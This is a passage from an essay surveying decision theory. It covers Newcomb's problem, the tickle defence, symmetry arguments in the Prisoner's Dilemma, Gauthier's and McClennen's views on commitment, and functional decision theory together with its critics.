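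A more serious problem is that act-independent knowledge is available in cases where almost nobody wants to use it. Suppose that in Nozick's example of a man choosing between scholarship and baseball, everyone with the gene becomes a scholar and nobody else does. Without knowing what he will choose, the man knows that he will choose scholarship only if he has the gene. By Horgan's reasoning, he may disregard the other outcomes and play baseball to avoid an early death. A one-boxer has to accept this or explain how the being's prediction differs from a gene.

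### Other routes to one box

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's own formula recommends taking one box. If the being is reliable, it should be right in nearly all the possible situations close to the actual one. So the closest situation in which you take one box is one where it predicted that, and the same holds for taking two. Dorst also gives an example of the past depending on a choice without backward causation. Whether you were one year away from going to the zoo a year ago depends on whether you go today.

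This is a good reason to doubt that "would" always expresses a causal relation, but a weaker reason to take one box, because a causal theorist can measure closeness differently, keeping the contents of the box fixed and supposing that the being erred. Causal theorists can also do without these conditionals. In the versions of causal decision theory by Skyrms and Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, you list the possible combinations of factors outside your influence, work out how well each act does under each combination, and weight the results by how probable you think each combination is. The expected value of two-boxing is still $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing.

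In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) defend backtracking by comparing a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball's flight, because it comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit bad shots, because the swing is a single movement. They think a rational person's psychology has the same sort of unity and shapes both the prediction and the choice. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. The comparison is also imperfect because planning to stop spoils the shot by affecting the earlier part of the swing, whereas a change of mind in front of the boxes doesn't affect anything the being did.

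*Two-boxing is irrational* has an argument that doesn't need backtracking. Once you have decided to take both boxes, you expect to get $1,000, and you still believe that you will get a million if you take one. So you can't say that you are taking both to get the most money, only that you will get more than you *would* have got otherwise. According to the paper, an aim of that kind justifies an act only if it leads to some aim you can state without "would". For example, a negotiator who wants to make more than a rival would have made, and believes the rival would have made $1 million, has a reason to make more than $1 million. The two-boxer has no such further aim. But two-boxers can reply that they aim to have the $1,000 in the transparent box, which they will get and the one-boxer won't. The one-boxer then has to answer that only the total matters, which brings back the original disagreement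 about which totals to compare.

### The tickle defence

Eells chose the other of Huttegger's two options. The standard example uses the statistician Ronald Fisher's hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that a gene causes both. (Smoking does cause lung cancer, but the example is about what you should do if you believed Fisher.) You would enjoy smoking, but you care much more about your health. Causal decision theorists say you should smoke, and functional decision theorists later agreed. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that you shouldn't, since smoking is evidence that you have the gene.

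According to the tickle defence, agents who know their own beliefs and desires gain no further evidence about a common cause from their act. The "tickle" is the feeling the gene produces, such as a craving for cigarettes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people carry the gene, and the craving affects 400 of the carriers and 100 of the others. Whether or not they carry the gene, 80% of the people with the craving smoke, and 20% of the people without it do.

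| | Smokers | Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the gene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craving | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| No craving | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 340 (68%) | 500 | 160 (32%) |

In the population as a whole, smokers are more than twice as likely as non-smokers to have the gene. But among people with the craving, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have it, and the same is true among people without the craving. So once we know whether someone has the craving, whether they smoke is no further evidence about the gene.

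Suppose that half the carriers get cancer and nobody else does, and that the value to you is 1 for smoking and −100 for cancer. If you don't know whether you have the craving, V is 1 − 34 = −33 for smoking and −16 for abstaining, so you abstain. If you know that you have it, V is 1 − 40 = −39 for smoking and −40 for abstaining. Smoking is then ahead by 1, the same margin as under U.

This version needs a craving that you can notice. In chapter 9 and in a 1982 book, Eells tried to remove that requirement. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that a common cause leads a rational person to act by giving that person beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If so, once you know what you believe and want, which Eells called a metatickle, your act gives you no further evidence about the cause. Eells applied the same argument to Newcomb's problem. Whatever the being noticed in you must affect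 your choice through your beliefs and desires, so once you know those, taking one box is no further evidence of a million, and V favours taking both.

### Does self-knowledge remove the conflict?

Jackson and Pargetter attacked the defence in "Where the Tickle Defence Goes Wrong" (1983), which became chapter 10. Eells (1985) records in *Causal Decision Theory* that they added a postscript on the metatickle version for the anthology, and he replied in chapter 11. The defence depends on two questionable assumptions: that you know your own desires, and that the gene influences your choice only through them.

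Lewis questioned the assumption about self-knowledge, because people act on desires they are unaware of. José Luis Bermúdez, quoted by thiagovscoelho, answers that you face a conflict between V and U only if you can work out both, which requires knowing your own probabilities and utilities. In the smoking example, somebody who has written down that smoking is worth 1 already knows that smoking appeals to them. This is persuasive for people who calculate V and U, but less so for somebody who is unsure how much they want to smoke and still needs advice. An evidential theorist would have to tell that person to treat abstaining as good news, which is the advice the defence was meant to avoid.

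The assumption about how the gene works matters just as much. Among people with the craving, if 90% of carriers smoke and only 40% of the others do, then 90% of smokers in that group now have the gene, compared with 40% of non-smokers. V is −44 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, even for people who know about their craving. Eells can reply that a gene with this extra influence must be making people act against their own judgement, so a rational person can learn nothing from the correlation. That may be right about a weakness of will, but it is less clearly right about a being that studies how people reason, since two people with the same beliefs and desires could weigh reasons differently.

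In chapter 13, "Common Causes, Smoking, and Lung Cancer", Levi takes up the same example. His earlier complaint about Newcomb's problem, that people confuse the chance of the act given the state with the chance of the state given the act, applies here too. In the original table, 68% of carriers smoke and 32% of other people do. If those rates hold but only one person in a hundred carries the gene, about 2.1% of smokers have it, compared with about 0.5% of non-smokers. Smokers' risk of cancer is then about 0.8 percentage points higher, which lowers the expected value of smoking by 0.8, while smoking itself adds 1. V is therefore higher for smoking, even before any introspection. So the claim that evidential decision theory forbids smoking depends on figures that the story usually leaves out.

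Skyrms raised a problem that remains even if you grant Eells both assumptions. Self-knowledge comes from deliberating, and deliberation takes time. Suppose you start undecided and think the million is 80 percentage points likelier if you take one box than if you take both. V is higher for taking one box whenever this gap is more than 0.1 points, because 0.1% of $1 million is $1,000. So you lean towards one box. As you notice yourself leaning, your act would give you less new evidence, and the gap shrinks. But in Skyrms's model it reaches zero only when you are certain what you will do. Before that it reaches 0.1 points, where the two acts have equal V and you have no reason to move further. If the gap is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is your probability of taking both boxes, this happens when *q* is about 0.03%, so you finish almost certain to take one box. You would end up taking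 both only if you had been almost certain of it from the start.

Huttegger thinks that more realistic models of deliberation avoid this result and lead evidential theorists to take both boxes more often than Skyrms supposed. The claim is modest, since the theories still conflict when people don't expect to be fully effective agents, for instance because they doubt they will carry out what they decide. Levi would object to the whole approach, because he has argued elsewhere that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to acts they are still deliberating about.

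Recent philosophers disagree about how widely the defence applies. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* is Gallow's review of a collection in which Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases you can learn enough about the prediction before you act for V to agree with U. Eells had used this point to defend evidential decision theory, whereas Bermúdez uses it to deny that real people ever face Newcomb problems. In the same collection, Reuben Stern argues that if you can choose in a way the being can't foresee, V favours choosing both boxes in that way. Gallow accepts this but points out that causal theorists recommend both boxes whether or not anyone can foresee the choice.

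Neal answers Bermúdez by describing predictors that people could build today, which might use someone's age, place of birth and grades. Neal stipulates that nothing you know about yourself changes how accurate you think the prediction is, given your choice. If such cases are possible, the tickle defence doesn't cover them, and evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, which Neal thinks is wrong. So the defence probably works for the usual smoking case, where the gene acts through a desire you can recognise, but it can't guarantee that evidential and causal decision theory always agree.

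### Davis on prisoners who reason alike

Davis argues in chapter 2, "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977), that two rational prisoners should cooperate, and defends the argument in chapter 15, "Is the Symmetry Argument Valid?" Howard (1988) traces the idea to Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966 without pressing it very hard. It concerns a single round, so it owes nothing to the rewards and punishments that make Tit for Tat work. In outline:

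1. What it is rational for you to do depends on the information you have. Maitzen and Wilson quote Davis making this assumption.
2. The prisoners have the same options, matching payoffs and the same information, so whatever is rational for one is rational for the other.
3. Both are rational, and each knows this about the other.
4. So they will do the same thing, and each can work this out. They will get 3 each or 1 each.
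5. Each prefers 3 to 1, so it is rational for each to cooperate.

A causal theorist can accept the first four steps and reject the move to the fifth. The prisoners *will* act alike, but it doesn't follow that if one acted differently, the other *would* too. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, makes this independence part of the definition of the game, so that each player would make the same choice whatever the other chose. If it is in fact rational for both to defect, a prisoner who cooperated would get 0, and knowing that this won't happen doesn't change what he would get.

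Howard's analogy for the symmetry argument also shows what is wrong with the argument. Two good students who do the same sum will get the same answer. But neither can make 12 the right answer by writing it down, and neither would choose an answer by asking which would be nicer for both to have. Likewise, the fact that the same choice is rational for both prisoners doesn't let either of them decide which choice that is.

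Davis's reply relies on the first premise. If rationality depends on your information, and you know that you will both choose alike, then you should not weigh the outcomes in which you choose differently. The dominance argument compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, but the 5 and the 0 belong to outcomes that both prisoners can rule out. Davis's argument is very close to Horgan's argument about the being, and it has the same weakness. Causal theorists agree that the unequal outcomes won't occur, but they still ask what would happen if one prisoner departed from what both are going to do.

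*Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) stresses that Davis defends cooperation only under certain conditions, and it limits the argument to a dilemma that the players face once. The conditions are demanding. If a prisoner merely thinks that the other is probably rational, or that two rational people might weigh the same reasons differently, step 4 becomes only probable, and the case for cooperating then has to rely on V.

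Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, avoids these worries with a different example. You cross a plain and come to what looks like a giant mirror, but when you push against it you feel a hand. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and your double always makes the same moves as you. Leslie suggests that you have twice the power you thought, because you can ensure that your double does something even though you can't cause it. A causal theorist will say that "ensure" here only means that your act is perfect evidence of your double's.

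The double also shows where Eells and Davis disagree. Ordinary prisoners who know their own reasons can already guess what a similar person will do, so by Eells's argument the choice itself adds no information and V favours defecting. But an exact double will share any last-minute change of mind, however well you know your own beliefs and desires, so V still favours cooperating and U still favours defecting.

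## Choosing a disposition, a plan or an algorithm: from Gauthier and McClennen to functional decision theory

Causal decision theorists can think it rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction but irrational to take one box afterwards. Gauthier and McClennen, writing about cooperation, disagreed with this kind of view. They argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition or adopt a plan, it is also rational to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later argued the same in writing about Newcomb's problem.

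### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In chapter 4, *Maximization Constrained*, Gauthier starts from Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a character called the Foole thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever breaking it pays. As *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) explains, Hobbes's answer involves two strategies, individual and joint, and two kinds of agent. (John Watkins's chapter 3, "Second Thoughts on Self-interest and Morality", also concerns how morality relates to self-interest.)

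Gauthier's straightforward maximizers do whatever is best for them given what they expect others to do, so they always defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Constrained maximizers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. A constrained maximizer has to judge a partner before their only round, without the past moves that Tit for Tat relies on.

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and never be victims of the rest, so they would do better. If nobody could see anything, they would lose this advantage. Gauthier thought that real people were somewhere in between, or "translucent". To see how translucent they need to be, let the payoffs be 1 for defecting alone, 2/3 for joint cooperation, 1/3 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers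 in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one. Each kind of person expects the 1/3 from joint defection, plus or minus what recognition and exploitation add:

- Constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximizer does better when *p*/*q* is greater than (*r* + 1)/*r*. Mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population are constrained maximizers, more than eleven times as likely if a tenth are, and about twice as likely if nearly everyone is. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, it is 2.5 rather than 3 when half the population are constrained maximizers.

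Gauthier's calculation takes other people's dispositions as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still found the argument defective. Franssen suggested that it works only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers who are not choosing rationally themselves. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.15 in the formula, constrained maximization is the better choice only if more than a third of the population already practise it, so nobody would gain by being the first to change in a population made up entirely of straightforward maximizers. People who are all choosing their dispositions at once can't treat *r* as given, because it depends on what they choose.

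The main objection, which applies even when the numbers are favourable, is that a disposition can be worth having although some of the acts it leads to are irrational. A shopkeeper who is known to fly into a destructive rage when cheated may never be cheated, but if someone did cheat him, wrecking the shop would still be foolish. Likewise, once you have convinced me that you are a constrained maximizer and I am going to cooperate, you would get 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating.

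Gauthier replied that rationality applies first to dispositions. A disposition is rational if no alternative would serve you better, and an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Straightforward maximizers have little ground to object, since by their own standard they would choose a different disposition. But this doesn't explain why a rational disposition should make the act rational. It also leaves unclear what having the disposition involves. If it forces you to cooperate, there is no choice left to assess, and if it doesn't, you still need a reason to turn down the extra third.

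### McClennen's resolute choice

Chapter 5, McClennen's "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice", is about plans. Its central example, which Yudkowsky (2010) works through in *Timeless Decision Theory*, is a game in which Row moves first and Column sees Row's move before replying. The table gives Row's payoff first and uses plainer names for the moves than McClennen did.

| | Column keeps faith | Column takes advantage |
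| --- | --- | --- |
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by taking advantage, whatever Row does. Row sees this and plays safe, so they get 2 each when they could have had 4 and 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players have a dominant move, but here only Column does, and Row would trust a Column who was going to keep faith. McClennen therefore traced the problem to "Column's own maximizing disposition".

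Column could pay for some device that makes taking advantage impossible, and end up with, say, 2.8 instead of 3. McClennen called someone who does this a sophisticated chooser. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will want later and act in advance to allow for it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser plans not to take advantage, carries out the plan and gets the full 3.

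McClennen also drew on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about individual choice. Yudkowsky uses it to show how a person's preferences can lose them money. There is a 34% chance that a game will continue past noon. If it does, a switch determines whether you get $2,400 for certain or a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, many people prefer the gamble, because a 33% chance of $2,500 looks better than a 34% chance of $2,400. If the game continues, they prefer the certain $2,400. If the switch starts on the certain $2,400, someone with these preferences might pay a penny to change it before noon and another to change it back afterward. A sophisticated chooser would pay to lock the switch, while a resolute one would set it once and leave it alone.

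The two examples differ in a way that matters for Newcomb's problem. In the Allais case your own preferences change, so making up your mind solves the problem. Column's preferences never change, and Column wants to commit only to influence Row. As Yudkowsky points out, a private resolution might not convince Row, and a Column who kept faith regardless would then get 1, the worst result. Column would be safer resolving to keep faith only if Row trusts.

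Resolute choice is less mysterious than Gauthier's account, because Column needs no special disposition and remains free to drop the plan. But it faces the same objection. Once Row has trusted Column, Column can still get 4 by taking advantage of Row, and it is not obvious that Column has a reason to settle for 3 just because the plan was worth adopting.

### From self-modifying AI to timeless decision theory

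Yudkowsky approached the question through AI in a blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). The post directs readers to *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* as a volume containing "Newcomb's original essay", though Nozick wrote it. In the post, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with access to its own source code can easily commit itself. If it would take two boxes but foresees that it might meet Newcomb's being, then by its own causal standard it should rewrite itself to take one box before the being makes its prediction.

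Causal theorists can accept all of this. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) acknowledge in *Functional Decision Theory* that such an agent would still use causal decision theory in any Newcomb problem already under way. So the argument, like Gauthier's, shows which agent to build or become, but not what to do once the boxes are in front of you.

For that, the post relies on the principle that you should never envy someone merely for their choice, since you could have made it too. The being rewards people for taking one box, however they reach that decision, so it isn't like a being that rewards a particular gene. The post also quotes the causal theorist James Joyce's 1999 answer that a two-boxer who wishes to be like a one-boxer is wishing for the one-boxer's options, not endorsing the choice. The envy principle therefore settles the matter only if you already think the choice is the sole difference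 between the two, which causal theorists deny.

*Timeless Decision Theory* gives a more careful argument, using commitment to separate Newcomb's problem from cases like smoking. In Yudkowsky's example, Newcomb's Soda, you are about to drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives you an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. People given the chocolate soda later receive $1 million, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

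Once you have drunk the soda, the conditional expected utility is $900,000 for chocolate ice cream and $101,000 for vanilla. If you commit to a flavour before drinking, your decision is no evidence about which soda you will get, and the figures are $500,000 for chocolate and $501,000 for vanilla. Yet the rewards are the same whether you commit early or choose on the spot. Yudkowsky concludes that evidential decision theory is inconsistent over time, and that causal decision theory is inconsistent in the same way in Newcomb's problem, where it favours taking one box beforehand and two boxes afterwards. Causal theorists answer that an early commitment causes the million to be there and a late choice doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks that if this difference counts, the difference in news value that evidential theorists can cite should count too.

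Yudkowsky agreed with McClennen that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones, but thought a decision method that never needs resoluteness would be better still. In timeless decision theory, you treat your decision as the output of an abstract computation, and choose the output that would be best if every run of that computation produced it. If the being simulated you, the simulation and your deliberation are two runs of one computation, so it makes no sense to suppose that they give different answers.

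This can sound like changing the past. Gardner described a version in which the box contains a large number and you get the million if the number is prime. You can't make a composite number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that in a deterministic world you can't change your own decision either. On his view you *determine* it, and in the same sense you determine what a correct simulation of you did yesterday. A causal theorist need not accept that the sense is the same, because your deliberation produces your act but didn't produce the simulation.

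### Functional decision theory at work

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe functional decision theory as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalization of the "updateless" theory that Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all of the AI's memories and sensory data as one string and must choose an output.

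Functional decision theory is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can infer that the other will too, even if neither affects the other, because their outputs depend on the same function. There is no such dependence between their colours, so if both happen to be pink, painting one green would tell you nothing about the other.

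The three theories can be written in the same form. Let E be an expected value, and let "do" mean setting something by intervention and updating only what depends on it:

- Evidential: E(utility | act = *a*)
- Causal: E(utility | do(act = *a*))
- Functional: E(utility | do(output of my decision function = *a*))

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, functional decision theory has you choose the output of your decision function. Setting it to "one box" changes both your act and the likely prediction, because the predictor based its prediction on a model of that function. The expected utilities are therefore the same as under evidential decision theory, and you take one box.

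If you play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself, the same function produces both moves. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, you get $1,000,000 if its output is "cooperate" and $1,000 if its output is "defect", so you cooperate. This resembles Davis's symmetry argument, but here you ignore the outcomes where the moves differ because one function can't return two outputs for the same input.

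In the smoking case, the condition that causes cancer does not model anyone's reasoning, so your chance of cancer is the same whatever your function's output is. Smoking is worth an extra $1,000 in the paper's figures, so you smoke, as causal decision theory recommends. Even if a gene works through people's reasoning, Yudkowsky argues in a similar example about chewing gum, it may affect which procedure you run but not what that procedure outputs. If your procedure's output were to abstain, everyone who ran it would abstain, with or without the gene, and abstaining would no longer be a sign of good health.

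The tickle defence makes the smoking case a doubtful example against evidential decision theory. Soares and Levinstein therefore use a different one, in which knowing your own desires doesn't help. An honest predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so you should pay according to evidential decision theory. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, and you should refuse according to both causal and functional decision theory.

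In each of these cases, functional decision theory gives the same answer as one of the older theories, but it differs from both when you have already seen what the predictor did. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, it recommends leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a case of Derek Parfit's. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take you to the city only if you are going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once you are there, paying gains you nothing and is evidence that you will have less money, so both older theories recommend not paying, and the driver leaves you behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of paying loses about $11,000 on average, counting the driver's mistakes, and a policy of refusing loses $990,000.

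| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Dilemma against your copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking (without the tickle defence) | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Both boxes transparent and full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Parfit's driver, on arrival | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

The hitchhiker is in the same position as McClennen's Column, who has already benefited from Row's trust. Like Gauthier, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself in advance, it is rational to behave as though you had.

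The citations show direct influence from McClennen's chapter but not from Gauthier's. *Timeless Decision Theory* cites McClennen's chapter 5 from the anthology itself and builds on its example, but doesn't list Gauthier in its references. *Functional Decision Theory* cites nothing from the anthology, and cites Nozick, Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis from their original publications. It names Gauthier among people who had explored similar ideas, as do Soares and Levinstein, but both papers cite his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten" for this.

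The resemblance to Gauthier is also incomplete. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate, but a functional decision theorist who cared only about the payoffs would defect against someone sure to cooperate no matter what, because that person's move doesn't depend on the theorist's decision function.

### Does it really do better?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, you are being blackmailed and can escape ruin with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer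 choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

The claim that functional decision theorists do better is easier to test, and Schwarz thinks it depends on how you measure success. Among people who have received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do better, and among people who see a million in a transparent box, those who take both boxes do better. Functional decision theorists do better only if you also count how often each kind of person gets into each situation.

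Even on that broader count, Schwarz describes a case in which they seem to do worse. You are sure that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't have children", you would probably not exist, so under the theory you should have them and be miserable. This is far from Gauthier's theory, in which you consider only what your own disposition brings about.

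A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the cases where functional decision theorists lose are impossible if the predictions are perfect, but rare if the predictions are merely very good, so the theory still wins on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted that selfish functional decision theorists would often do better on average across a population, but preferred to ask which theory does better in each decision problem, however people came to face it. Another defender suggested that when you receive the blackmailer's letter, you may be only a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real. That reply is weaker if the blackmailer predicts people by running conscious simulations of them, but most predictors don't work that way.

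Schwarz's technical objection may be more serious. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if your decision function outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition implies both that the box would be full and that it would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" and point out that mathematicians often reason about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't yet know the answer, whereas an agent may be almost certain of its own output and still have to consider the alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has an accurate map of what depends on its decision function, and acknowledge that nobody has shown how to construct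 one from evidence. Schwarz asks why the theory needs impossible suppositions, when you could instead suppose that you are the kind of person who takes two boxes.

Schwarz has another explanation of why refusing blackmail and cooperating look attractive. Someone who cares about a twin's prison sentence as much as their own will stay silent under causal decision theory, and someone proud enough will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would therefore build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. Such concern explains cooperation between people who have it, but it changes the payoffs, so it doesn't give purely selfish players a way out of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

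*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins by noting that many people in the online "rationality" community take the theory very seriously, while most academic decision theorists don't. The theory has received some academic attention, however, since the *Journal of Philosophy* published a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by Levinstein and Soares (2020).

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people on both sides say which theory gets Newcomb's problem right without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander measures a theory by the average payoff people would get if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it. Let *x* be the small prize, *z* the large one, and *d* the amount by which following causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the chance that the being predicts two boxes. Causal decision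 theorists always gain *x* from the second box and lose *dz* on average from the first, so they do better only if *d* is less than *x*/*z*. With the usual amounts, *d* would have to be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

If the being judges people only by things like age and education, which their decision theory doesn't affect, then *d* is zero and followers of causal decision theory earn more. If the being can detect how people reason, followers of evidential decision theory almost certainly earn more. On Sjölander's assumptions, followers of any other theory that always recommends taking one box earn the same as followers of evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory is such a theory when the being predicts from how people reason and is accurate enough. These results make the claim about performance precise, but a causal theorist can accept them and still take both boxes,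 because they concern which theory a policy-maker should teach before the being makes its prediction.
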